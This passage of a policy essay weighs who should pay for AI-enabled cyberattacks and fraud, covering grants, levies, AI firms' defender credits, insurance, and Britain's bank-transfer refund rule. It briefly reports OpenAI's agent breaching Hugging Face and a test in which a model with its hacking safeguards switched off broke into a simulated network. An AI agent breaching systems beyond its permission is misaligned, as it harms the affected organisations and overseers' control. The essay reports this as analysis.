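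Public money can also stop, or come with terms that a recipient will not accept. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, which supports another widely used programming language, withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant because it would not accept conditions restricting its diversity work. In January 2026, as Willison noted, Anthropic gave the foundation the same amount over two years. Federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps local governments and utilities defend themselves, ended in September 2025, and a year later OpenAI announced a pilot scheme with the center.

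Public spending may also replace private precautions. Kunreuther and Heal mention a model of fire departments by Orszag and Stiglitz, in which homeowners invest less when the government invests more. A town that expects the state to rescue its servers might postpone buying new ones. Grants that pay only part of the cost, or only for shared work such as repairing a software library, are less likely to have this effect.

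### A levy, and the vaccine fund

A levy is a charge on an industry, set in advance, that doesn't depend on proof that a given firm caused a given harm. The United States has used one to help clean up contaminated land. Its vaccine injury fund is the better model for compensating people, because claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. They add the tax to the price, and the tax revenue goes into a trust fund.

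The family of an injured child files a claim against the government instead of suing the company. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon each should appear. If a child has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Families never have to prove carelessness, but for injuries outside the table they must prove causation. The fund pays for medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually also pays the family's legal fees, even if the claim fails, as long as the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. In exchange, families must go to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and the law limits what they can sue for afterwards. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

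Such a fund would spare the father in the voice fraud the hardest parts of a lawsuit, which are tracing the program and proving that its maker was careless. But his claim would be harder to verify than a vaccine injury claim. Medical records show when a child was vaccinated and when she fell ill, while the father has only a bank statement and his memory of a call. The fund could not easily tell a cloned voice from a good mimic, or an honest claim from an invented one. It would probably have to cover all frauds of this kind, whatever the method, and pay small claims by a simple formula, because a hearing could cost more than the $8,000 at stake.

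Deciding what to tax is harder for AI than for vaccines. A vaccine manufacturer knows how many doses it has sold, but nobody can count the copies of a program that people share. A tax on revenue is easy to collect and has some support in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to Axios in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of revenue from the use of AI models could go to the government, though he was thinking of workers who lose their jobs. However, this tax would fall on companies that sell access to models they still control. A developer that gives its model's weights away would pay little, although nobody can withdraw the copies. A tax on computing power would reach people who run those copies on rented machines, but also hospitals and students who do no harm. Neither tax would reach fraudsters who run copies on their own computers.

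The rate of a levy also affects whether firms have a reason to improve safety. The vaccine tax is the same for a safer and a less safe vaccine against the same disease, so it doesn't reward safety. The United States leaves that to the regulators who approve vaccines. A flat levy on AI firms wouldn't reward safety either, and there would be no such regulators to make up for it. If firms with better safeguards paid less, they would have a reason to improve, but somebody independent would have to inspect the safeguards. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* recommends combining such inspections with regulation and insurance for private security generally.

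A levy can also pay for prevention, which the vaccine fund does not do. In the library example, each firm that uses the library pays a $1,000 levy, and the levy prevents more than $2 million a year in losses that the largest firm's two engineers would not have prevented.

### What AI firms have given

Voluntary funding has arrived faster than any levy could. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the company's first commitments, made when it limited Mythos to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) adds a fund for organisations that help the volunteers who maintain open-source projects.

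According to the grant-listing website Granted AI, OpenAI first offered credits to defenders alongside Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that gives people more freedom to use its models for security work once OpenAI has verified their identity. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a much larger programme for organisations with small security budgets. The OpenAI Foundation has separate money, and Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to invest at least $1 billion in a year across medicine, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience.

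| Commitment | Amount | Form | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 (Anthropic) | Up to $100 million | Credits for using Mythos | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 (Anthropic) | $4 million | Money | $2.5 million to the open-source security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 (Anthropic) | $35 million | Credits | Organisations securing open-source software |
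| Cybersecurity Grant Program (Granted AI) | $10 million | Credits for using OpenAI's models | Defenders of open-source software |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 (OpenAI) | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Water and power companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers |
| AI Resilience programme (Zaremba) | Over $130 million | Grants the OpenAI Foundation was finalising | Work on biological and computer security, model safety and young people |

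The companies have also given money jointly. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and many other open-source projects, announced $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Zaremba also puts the OpenAI Foundation's work in the years ahead at $25 billion, but that covers curing diseases as well as resilience.

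These amounts are not comparable, dollar for dollar, with tax money. Excluding its share of the joint grant, Anthropic's commitments in the table and its gift to the Python foundation total about $140 million, of which $5.5 million, or 4%, is cash. The rest is credit for its own product at prices it sets, which probably costs it less than the face value and may win it customers. OpenAI's $1 billion is also largely subsidised use of its models. OpenAI aims to have defenders use the $1 billion within six months and has not promised a similar sum for the following year.

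Credits buy more searching, but people to check the results are now scarcer. By October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, and people had been able to review only about 6,000. In announcing its wider Cyber Mission the same day, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. Models can also write repairs, and many Glasswing partners use them to do so. But a volunteer still has to check that each repair breaks nothing else, and credits don't provide the volunteer with an income. For this work, a modest public grant in cash might achieve more than a much larger grant of credits.

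Voluntary giving also leaves the companies to choose whom they defend. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company picked about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They had to meet its security requirements, and a successful attack on their code had to be potentially catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it means a regional hospital in a poor country would be among the last to get access. OpenAI is starting with the United States and says it will expand to partner countries. Neither company is accountable to the people it leaves out, whereas the American grant law reserved a share for rural areas.

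The companies can reply that a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for thieves, so somebody has to vet the users. That is a good reason to limit direct access but a weaker one to limit who benefits. Anthropic now lets security products run Mythos in the background and give customers only the result, such as a suggested repair, so far more organisations can use it safely. The company has also suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over work like Glasswing. Such a body could choose the recipients by published rules and pay maintainers in cash, while the AI companies still supply the models.

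### Paying for careless release

The objection that troubles people most is that public money rewards the companies that created the danger. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, reports that OpenAI announced the money while under scrutiny over its own agent's breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was at least offering its own resources. If taxpayers pay instead, a developer can release a harmful capability, keep the revenue and leave the public to buy the defences.

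Whether taxpayers are subsidising the developer depends on what the developer would otherwise have paid. In the worked example, a developer with no legal duty to pay will release the software whether or not the government helps the banks and platforms, so public money only relieves the victims and intermediaries. Public money does encourage careless release if it replaces a charge the developer would have faced, or if it leads legislators to think a charge is no longer needed.

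Governments can avoid this by funding defence and charging for release separately. A fund could pay the father without waiting for the lawsuit, then seek to recover the money from the developer if it had been careless. A levy could be higher for developers that publish a dangerous capability without testing it. Both would give a developer a reason to hesitate before its next release, but neither would collect much from one that gave its software away years ago and has no money. For that software, the money has to come from taxpayers, from AI firms and intermediaries that had no part in the release, or from the victims.

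## The case for leaving the cost with potential victims

Leaving the loss with victims requires no court, inspector or fund, and it is mostly what happens now. A stronger argument for it is that a potential victim usually knows better than anyone else what he could lose. A wedding photographer whose archive exists nowhere else should pay for several backups, while a café could lose its computer and still open the next morning. A single backup rule for both would require too little of the photographer or too much of the café.

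Potential victims also decide how much there is to steal. A shop can choose not to store its customers' card numbers, and a family can keep most of its savings in an account that doesn't allow instant transfers. They have less reason to take these precautions if someone else will refund every loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Simon Field, of the British Home Office's research unit, thought moral hazard explained why American car owners did so little about theft. He estimated the cost of car theft in 1985 at $6 billion, or about $45 per car, which would have justified spending a few hundred dollars on security built into each car. But most of that cost reached owners through insurance premiums and government spending, so an owner who took more care saved very little. Britain's refund rule is the best test of whether bank customers behave the same way.

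### Charging the polluter without paying the neighbours

Some economists who wanted to charge polluters also supported leaving losses with victims. Baumol (1972), in *On Taxation and the Control of Externalities*, argued that a tax on smoke, set at the harm done by one more unit, is enough by itself. He thought the neighbours should not receive compensation that rises with their losses, because it would leave them no reason to avoid the smoke. Baumol and Wallace Oates later developed this result in a well-known textbook.

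Suppose an AI service that its developer still controls increases break-ins at 1,000 small firms. Each firm expects to lose $5,000 a year, and backups costing $1,000 would cut that to $2,000. If the developer pays for the harm through a tax, each firm still bears its own losses, so it buys backups, and backups and losses together total $3 million a year. If the developer compensates the firms instead, none of them buys backups, and losses total $5 million. In both cases the developer pays for all the remaining harm, so it has a reason to make the service safer.

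Baumol and Oates made an exception for harms that one victim uses up, such as sulphur that falls on one garden and therefore not on the next. They thought efficiency required paying those victims. Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, showed that payment matters only if victims can freely choose how much of the harm to accept, as a landowner might agree to take rubbish for a fee. Gardeners can't choose how much acid rain falls on their gardens. They can spread lime to limit the damage, which lowers the tax the polluter should pay, but they have enough reason to do that without compensation. Fraud is similar, because a thief can't spend the same hour on two families, and nobody wants to pay people to accept more fraud.

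The result is compatible with helping victims. If the government shared the tax money equally among the 1,000 firms, regardless of what each had lost, they would all still buy backups. But the result doesn't justify leaving victims to pay while nobody else is charged. In Baumol's analysis, victims bear their own losses because a tax already restrains the polluter, and no tax does that once a program has spread.

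### How far basic security goes

If ordinary care stops most attacks, it makes sense to give potential victims a strong reason to take it. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defending their computers, said it had seen a sharp increase since September in attacks that used AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the agency said that nearly everything it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". The agents' activity was also conspicuous, so defenders who were watching could detect it easily, though future tools may be less conspicuous.

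This is good evidence for the view, but it describes the attacks of one autumn, mostly by people using cheap open models and tools that anyone can find. A week later the NCSC reported a test of stronger models. Britain's AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy that followed many of the recommended practices and had no deliberately planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, broke through in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven completed attempts, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

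The network had no security staff to notice the intruder, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The NCSC warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027, and now wants organisations to repair internet-connected systems within hours. Basic security may still be the best protection, but it is becoming more expensive.

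Organisations neglected security while bearing most of their own losses. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses. Some may have judged the risk correctly when attacks were rarer, but others were probably saving money by putting the people whose data they held at risk.

### When the victim is also a guardian

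A hospital that suffers a break-in is a victim, but it is also responsible for protecting its patients' records. The patients can't inspect its servers, and few would choose a hospital for its computer security. Leaving the cost with potential victims could therefore mean leaving it with the hospital or with its patients.

Suppose a break-in at a clinic would cost the clinic $200,000 and its patients $800,000. The chance of a break-in is 10% a year, and better security costing $30,000 a year would halve it. If the clinic bears only its own loss, the security saves it an average of $10,000 a year, so it doesn't buy it. If the clinic must also cover the patients' losses, the security saves it an average of $50,000 a year and is worth buying.

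American law already pushes organisations in this direction. In 2017, hackers took records on about 147 million people from Equifax through a flaw in its web software. A fix had been available for about two months, but Equifax had not installed it everywhere. In 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine, through a remote login that required no second proof of identity. As Surnow notes, government bodies sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect people's data, and Equifax settled a similar case in 2019. Both companies could have taken the missing precaution for a tiny fraction of what the break-in cost them.

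Even at its upper limit of $700 million, the Equifax settlement comes to less than $5 for each person whose data hackers took. It is better understood as a deterrent to carelessness by other companies than as compensation.

Surnow thinks it unfair to punish a breached company that took reasonable care when its software supplier was at fault. If an attacker exploits a flaw that nobody else knew about, a hospital could not have installed a fix, but the supplier might have found the flaw before selling the product. She wants the government to decide whether suppliers can be liable for insecure software, as carmakers can be for unsafe cars. A negligence rule would already protect a hospital that took reasonable care, but without a claim against the supplier, its patients would still bear the loss.

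### Visible and hidden precautions

Even someone who bears the whole of his own loss may take the wrong precautions. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, imagined a large number of identical households and a number of thieves. Each household spends x on precautions. A thief who gets in takes s(x), which falls as x rises, and p is the chance that one gets in. The household wants to minimise

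p × s(x) + x

Precautions against theft can benefit a household in three ways. They may reduce what a thief takes once he is inside, and visible ones, such as window bars, may send him to another house. If everyone takes precautions, theft also becomes less profitable and thieves attempt it less often. But no single household gains noticeably from its own contribution to this third effect, so it ignores that effect when deciding what precautions to take.

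| Who decides | Thief takes less | Thief goes elsewhere | Fewer thefts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One household, visible precaution | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| One household, hidden precaution | Counts | No effect | Ignored |
| All households together | Counts | No effect | Counts |

Households therefore buy fewer hidden precautions than they would agree on together, and they may buy too many or too few visible ones. Shavell thought the ideal level of precautions for society was lower than what households would agree on, because he treated stolen goods as merely changing hands and counted only the thieves' effort and the cost of precautions as waste. For people who count the victims' losses, as the earlier fraud example does, the households' joint choice is the better standard.

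A hypothetical example shows both mistakes. Thieves break into 100 of 1,000 firms each year and take $10,000 each time, so the firms lose $1 million. A visible alarm costs $700 a year and sends thieves to other firms. Any one firm can save about $1,000 by buying an alarm, so they all do. Thieves then have no easier target, and break-ins fall only to 80. The firms now spend $700,000 on alarms and lose $800,000 to theft, for a total of $1.5 million. A hidden safe costs $400 a year and cuts the takings from each break-in to $7,000. A firm that buys one saves only $300 a year on average, so none does. If they all did, and break-ins fell to 50 as a result, the safes and the losses would total $750,000.

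LoJack, a car tracker, allowed economists to measure the benefit of a hidden precaution. If a car is stolen, the police switch on its radio transmitter and follow the signal. Since nothing on the car shows that it has the device, installing one does not make that particular car less likely to be stolen, and any fall in thefts benefits everyone. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) relied on LoJack reaching American cities at different times, beginning in Massachusetts in 1986. It studied 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994, allowing for differences in the local economy, policing and the age of the population.

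*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 1997) reports that car theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after LoJack, a car-tracking device, arrived. Some of that drop may have had other causes. The paper also reports that every three devices in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary. The police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and the average loss was about $1,000 with LoJack instead of $4,000.

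LoJack also threatened the workshops that strip stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars carry the device, a workshop that takes in 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one that leads the police there. With 100 cars, the chance is 95%. Police in Los Angeles broke up 53 such workshops.

At $4,000 a theft, each device saved roughly $1,300 a year, nearly all of it for people other than its owner. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas the social benefit of one more device was as much as 15 times its cost. Yet owners had little reason to buy one, particularly if they had theft insurance. Insurers offered much smaller discounts than the benefit justified, presumably because many of the prevented thefts would have been from other insurers' customers.

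Where thieves could tell which cars had LoJack, some of the benefit disappeared. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, studied its introduction in Mexico, where Ford fitted it to certain new models in certain states and Ford dealers advertised which ones. Thefts of those models fell in those states, but thefts rose in neighbouring states, especially for the same models.

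A family code word works more like the American LoJack, because a fraudster calling with a cloned voice can't know in advance which families have one. If most families did, the calls would earn less and fraudsters might make fewer of them. But each family considers only its own protection, so too few adopt one. Visible defences can cause the opposite problem by diverting attackers to other victims. Automated hacking may weaken this effect, because an agent that can try every company on a list with little effort has less need to choose the easiest.

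### Insurance, and what insurers ask for

Insurance can let potential victims share the cost without any one of them being ruined. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of a break-in that costs $500,000. A small firm might not survive that loss, but it could pay an insurer $7,000 a year, of which $5,000 on average would go to claims.

Insurers limit moral hazard by leaving customers part of the loss and by asking about their security. They commonly want a second proof of identity at login, backups that an intruder can't reach, and software that detects break-ins. A firm that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, because the firm had overstated its use of a second proof of identity at login. The firm agreed to the cancellation.

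Insurers also exclude some losses. Since March 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Chubb, another large insurer, has used a clause that gives customers 45 days to repair a published flaw, after which they bear a growing share of any resulting loss. Surnow puts the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks at 2.3 years in 2018 and 1.5 days in 2026, so attackers may now be using a flaw for most of the 45 days. Cutting the period to a few days would encourage faster repairs, but it would also leave more of the loss with firms that have no one to make them.

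Automated attacks could also strain insurance by exploiting a flaw in widely used software and causing thousands of claims in a week. An insurer can pay for break-ins that happen one at a time out of everyone's premiums, but to prepare for so many claims at once, it would have to hold much more money in reserve, charge more or exclude such events.

### Small and foreign firms

The argument from incentives holds only if firms with a reason to defend themselves can do so. Surnow doubts that small firms can, since she expects them to remain shut out of the most advanced security models, as they were at first from Mythos. Even when a comparable model becomes available, a small firm may be unable to afford to use it or to pay people to act on what it finds. Security researchers have complained that safeguards make public models almost useless for defence. AI companies have since announced subsidised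 programmes that should narrow the gap, but these are voluntary and limited.

Foreign firms face an extra barrier. Surnow describes a White House attempt to bar them from Mythos, and government controls so abrupt that Anthropic had to cut off access to two models broadly. A company in Kenya or Peru may therefore be legally unable to buy the best defence, even if it has every reason to. Surnow expects attackers who want large ransoms to increasingly target rich companies abroad, while small firms suffer most within the United States. This could also leave fewer competitors in industries that handle sensitive data, because security would become another cost that only large firms could afford.

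She suggests that the AI company, or a third party it trusts, search customers' networks for flaws, much as some security products now run Mythos in the background. Small firms could then buy protection instead of expertise. They would still have to pay for it, and a firm that can't afford repairs gains little from a longer list of flaws. Among such firms, leaving the cost with the victims mainly determines which ones go bankrupt.

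### What an individual can do

Individuals have even fewer options. The father in the voice fraud could do very little beyond agreeing on a code word. In the worked example, keeping all customers vigilant costs $30 million a year and prevents only $3 million of fraud once the platform's filter and the bank's checks are running. Making the father bear the full $8,000 would therefore lead to very little prevention that is worth its cost.

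Bearing a smaller share of the loss would preserve most of a victim's incentive to be careful. If the father had to bear the first $100, he would still have a reason to be suspicious, and a refund would not make up for the hour of panic, the shame or the trouble of claiming the money back. A rule could also require him to report the fraud promptly, which is the most useful thing he can do once the money is gone. People who deliberately ignore a specific warning are a harder case, and it might be reasonable for them to bear a larger share if they were calm enough to understand the warning.

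Evidence on car theft also suggests that individuals do better when someone else builds in the precaution. Field had proposed compulsory security standards for all cars because buyers would not demand enough security themselves. Farrell, in *The Great American Car Crime Decline*, found that American vehicle theft fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020, after legislation encouraged manufacturers to fit better security to the most stolen models. Thefts of cars with immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key, fell by 80% relative to a matched group of cars. Buyers probably paid for the immobilisers in the price of the car, but they didn't have to choose them, install them or remember to switch them on.

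## Does prevention follow the bill? Evidence from payment fraud

Legislators who order banks to refund fraud victims hope this will lead the banks to prevent more fraud, much as legislation led carmakers to fit immobilisers. The worked example assumed that it would. Britain has required banks to refund victims of most bank-transfer fraud since October 2024, and there is now enough data to check the assumption.

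### Who pays in Britain

British regulators call frauds like the father's authorised push payment scams, because the victim sends the money himself. British consumers lost £460 million to them in 2023. If the father banked in Britain and sent £8,000, his bank would have to refund him within five business days, less an optional charge of up to £100. It could then collect half of the refund from the student's bank. His bank could refuse the refund if he had been careless, for example by ignoring a relevant warning, unless a vulnerability had made it harder for him to protect himself.

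The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, for up to £85,000 a claim. It leaves out payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between accounts at the same bank.

Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code that began in 2019. In 2023 the code's members returned 68% of what their customers lost, while payment firms outside it returned 17%. The rule therefore changed the position of some firms much more than others:

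| Payment firm | Before | Since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's bank, in the code | Refunded most losses and bore the cost alone | Bears half of each refund |
| Victim's bank, outside the code | Refunded little | Bears half of each refund |
| Bank that received the money | Generally paid nothing | Bears half of each refund |

In principle, the split reduced what a code member paid for each refund. The split gave the firm slightly less reason to stop its customers from paying thieves, but much more reason to stop thieves from using its accounts.

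### How the evaluators measured the effect

The fullest evidence comes from the *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) by the consultancy Frontier Economics. The regulator that wrote the rule commissioned it, so the method deserves a close look.

The evaluators had no control group because the rule took effect for every payment firm at about the same time, and they judged that fraud in other countries differed too much for a fair comparison. Instead, they tested whether firms did more to prevent fraud, whether the refunds were the reason, and whether fraud then fell. The regulator used its legal powers to collect monthly data from 23 firms that handle about 95% of payments in Britain's instant transfer system. The evaluators also had 15 replies to a voluntary survey and held 25 interviews, 11 of them with payment firms.

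The evaluators dated each fraud by its payment. Someone who buys trainers from a fake shop soon notices that they have not arrived, but someone with a fake investment may believe in it for 18 months. Counting frauds by the date of the claim would therefore have put many old ones into the period after the rule began. To treat all months alike, the evaluators counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which captured about 80% of the money.

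They compared April to December 2023, before firms knew the final rule, with its first year, October 2024 to September 2025. Firms were preparing during the nine months between, so those months had their own term in the model:

monthly loss = a + b₁ × transition + b₂ × after + summer adjustments

"Transition" is 1 in the nine months of preparation and 0 otherwise, and "after" is 1 once the rule applied. The summer adjustments allow for a yearly peak. The coefficient b₂ is the gap between the new monthly loss and the old one. It was −£6.1 million, a fall of about 21%, or £73 million a year. Moving the start of the transition by three months either way gave a fall of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month, and dropping the summer adjustments made the fall larger. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million transferred, so the fall did not come from people making fewer transfers.

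### Why the worst firms matter

Fraud can fall after a rule is introduced without the rule having caused the fall. The best evidence on whether it did is which firms improved. The rule charges each firm in proportion to the fraud that passes through it, so the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose.

Before the rule, the worst receiving firms took in 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total transfers, as the best. Frontier Economics found that the five worst then cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five best cut it by 23% at most, and some did not cut it at all. Among sending firms, the five worst cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. If scammers had merely become less active, or the public more suspicious, fraud should have fallen by similar proportions everywhere.

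The interviews also suggest that the refund rule led firms to do more to prevent fraud. One firm outside the old code described a review led by its chief executive and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It began to hold risky payments, watch incoming money more closely and warn customers more clearly. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. A code member said that without the rule it would not have taken on major work against rented accounts at that time.

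Other factors could explain part of the pattern. A firm can have a bad nine months by chance, perhaps because one gang found a gap in its checks, and would then improve without any rule. The difference between the best and worst firms was too wide to be chance alone, but chance could have exaggerated the falls. In October 2023 and October 2024, the regulator also extended a service to smaller firms that checks whether the name on an account matches the name the payer typed. Some of those firms were probably among the worst performers. From the end of October 2024, a new law let banks hold suspicious payments for longer. The rule probably caused a good part of the fall, but the data cannot separate its effect from the effects of chance and these other changes.

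To counter callers who pose as bank staff, one code member added a notice to its app that shows whether the bank is really on the phone. Together with new detection rules, the notice cut reports of the scam by more than 70%. A legislature listing duties might easily have missed this idea, and the advantage of full liability in the worked example was that it led to such ideas. But the bank was already refunding victims before the rule, so the rule may not have prompted the notice.

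### What the prevention cost

Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, most of it on detecting and preventing fraud and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reports. These figures are rough because the evaluators scaled them up from the answers of 17 firms, which found it hard to separate spending due to the rule from what they would have spent anyway.

Firms returned 65% of losses instead of 54%, but fraud fell enough that the refunds cost the industry no more than before. The burden was uneven, though, and at one firm the extra refunds came to 2.6% of revenue.

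Without the refunds, which only move money, the calculation in millions of pounds a year looks like this:

| | If costs were high | If costs were low |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in domestic scam losses | 73 | 73 |
| Firms' new costs | −56 | −44 |
| **Net gain so far** | **17** | **29** |
| Expected fall in scams not yet reported | 18 | 18 |
| Growth in scams that send money abroad | −39 | −39 |
| **Net gain with both** | **−4** | **8** |

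The £18 million addition is based on the assumption that scams that take longer to surface, such as fake investments, fell as much as the others. The £39 million addition is a worst case, in which the rule caused all the growth in scams that send money abroad.

The evaluators didn't measure what delayed payments and extra checks cost honest customers. Before the rule began, the regulator expected this cost to be £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting it from the last row of the table would give anything from a loss of £29 million to a gain of £2 million. But the evaluators also assumed that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule, although online payments were growing and fraudsters had better AI tools. If losses would otherwise have risen by 10%, the rule prevented about £35 million a year more than the table shows. Fewer victims also means less shame and distress,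 which the table leaves out. The rule was therefore probably worth its cost, but not by a wide margin.

### Why the headlines said fraud rose

In June 2026, a few weeks before the evaluation appeared, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, published figures that seemed to contradict it. Seers, in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*, reported that losses to authorised scams rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* acknowledged victims were better off but said refunds were not stopping the fraud.

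Much of the conflict comes from how each source dates a scam. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes many investment scams from before the rule. When the evaluators regrouped their own data by the date of the claim, they also found an upward trend, which matched UK Finance's once they excluded investment scams from UK Finance's figures.

Delay is a weaker explanation for the newer figures. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised scams rose 25% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026, to 138,345 cases, and losses rose 22%, to £316 million. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice quickly, so most of them must have been recent.

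The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counts only claims under the rule and describes their number as steady after an early rise. UK Finance also counts payments abroad and by larger companies, so some of the growth in its figures may come from payments the rule doesn't cover. The evidence fits a single drop in losses better than a continuing decline, as one would expect if the rule prompted firms to catch up on neglected precautions while fraudsters kept adapting.

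### Whether customers became careless

Some banks had warned that customers who expected refunds would stop taking care. So far there is little sign of this. Over the first 18 months, firms refused about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and in the first quarter of 2026 they refused 2%. The share of claims from repeat victims was already rising before the rule and did not rise faster afterwards. Confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of claims by value.

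But these measures are weak. Nobody recorded refusals for lack of caution before the rule, so there is no baseline, and firms said the standard was hard to enforce even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm refused more than 25% of claims for lack of caution, while others never refused a claim on that basis. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, though all of the increase came from a group of larger firms outside the old code.

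More importantly, most customers had not heard of the rule. In a January 2025 survey of 1,509 people, only 24% knew about it, and about half of recent victims had not tried to get their money back. People cannot become careless because of a refund they do not expect. But carelessness could still increase as more people learn about refunds. Among people whose bank had refunded them before, 53% were confident of getting their money back another time, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims.

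If reimbursement makes customers less careful, the effect will probably appear first in small purchases. One bank complained that customers no longer had a reason to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace. Payments in purchase scams rose by more than 10% after the rule began, but banks' checks concentrate on large or unusual payments, so small scams would have grown anyway as large ones became harder. The scam against the father is less exposed to this problem, because he pays out of fear that his daughter is in jail and hardly considers a refund.

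### Where the fraud began and where it went

The rule charges only payment firms, but most scams start elsewhere. In the regulator's 2024 data, 69% of cases began on online platforms, which bore none of the cost of refunds, and 12% began with calls or texts. Online platforms accounted for 30% of losses and telephone networks for 31%, so the average loss was about six times as large in cases that began with a call or text. Platforms matter most for reducing the number of victims, but telephone companies matter just as much for costly frauds like the father's.

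This is the problem in the worked example, where the bank pays for everything while the platform leaves its filter off. Firms told Frontier Economics about better monitoring and larger fraud teams, but even sharing data proved difficult. Each firm gains from shared data only if many others take part, small firms face high costs, and attempts to make sharing compulsory had stalled. Persuading social networks to act would be harder still. UK Finance wants stronger duties on platforms and telephone companies, and Business Quarter reports that the proposals could require them to contribute money. The banks would gain from that, but the figures support their case.

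Fraudsters also adapted through displacement, which means moving misuse to targets or channels that a measure does not cover. Losses to scams that sent money abroad, which the rule does not cover, had been stable for several years but nearly tripled from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, about half of the £73 million it saved at home was lost abroad instead. That is the same share as in the pessimistic version of the worked example, where displacement used up most of the gain.

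The consumer group Which? also pointed to sharp growth in transfers within the same bank, another gap in the rule. Scams that sent money to cryptocurrency exchanges grew too, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rule. After banks tightened checks on large payments, some fraudsters asked victims for several smaller ones instead.

### The burden of proof at cash machines

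An older comparison suggests that the rules of proof can matter as much as the rules on who pays. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, compares how countries handled disputes over cash-machine withdrawals that customers denied making. In the United States, the bank had to refund the customer unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible because the bank held all the records.

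According to Anderson, British banks grew careless and then suffered a wave of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security. An American bank lost money whenever its system failed, so it had a reason to buy whatever reduced fraud. A bank that can turn complaints away has less reason to spend well and learns less about where thieves are getting in.

John Munden, a British policeman, complained about withdrawals he said he had not made, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996. Few customers would have pursued a complaint if they risked being convicted.

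Anderson compared a few countries whose banks differed in many other ways, so his account is weaker evidence than the British evaluation, but it covers a long period instead of a single year. The American rule came from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which puts the burden of proof on the bank when a customer disputes an electronic withdrawal, and from *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), in which a judge refused to take a bank's computer records over the customer's word.

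### Chip cards and the move online

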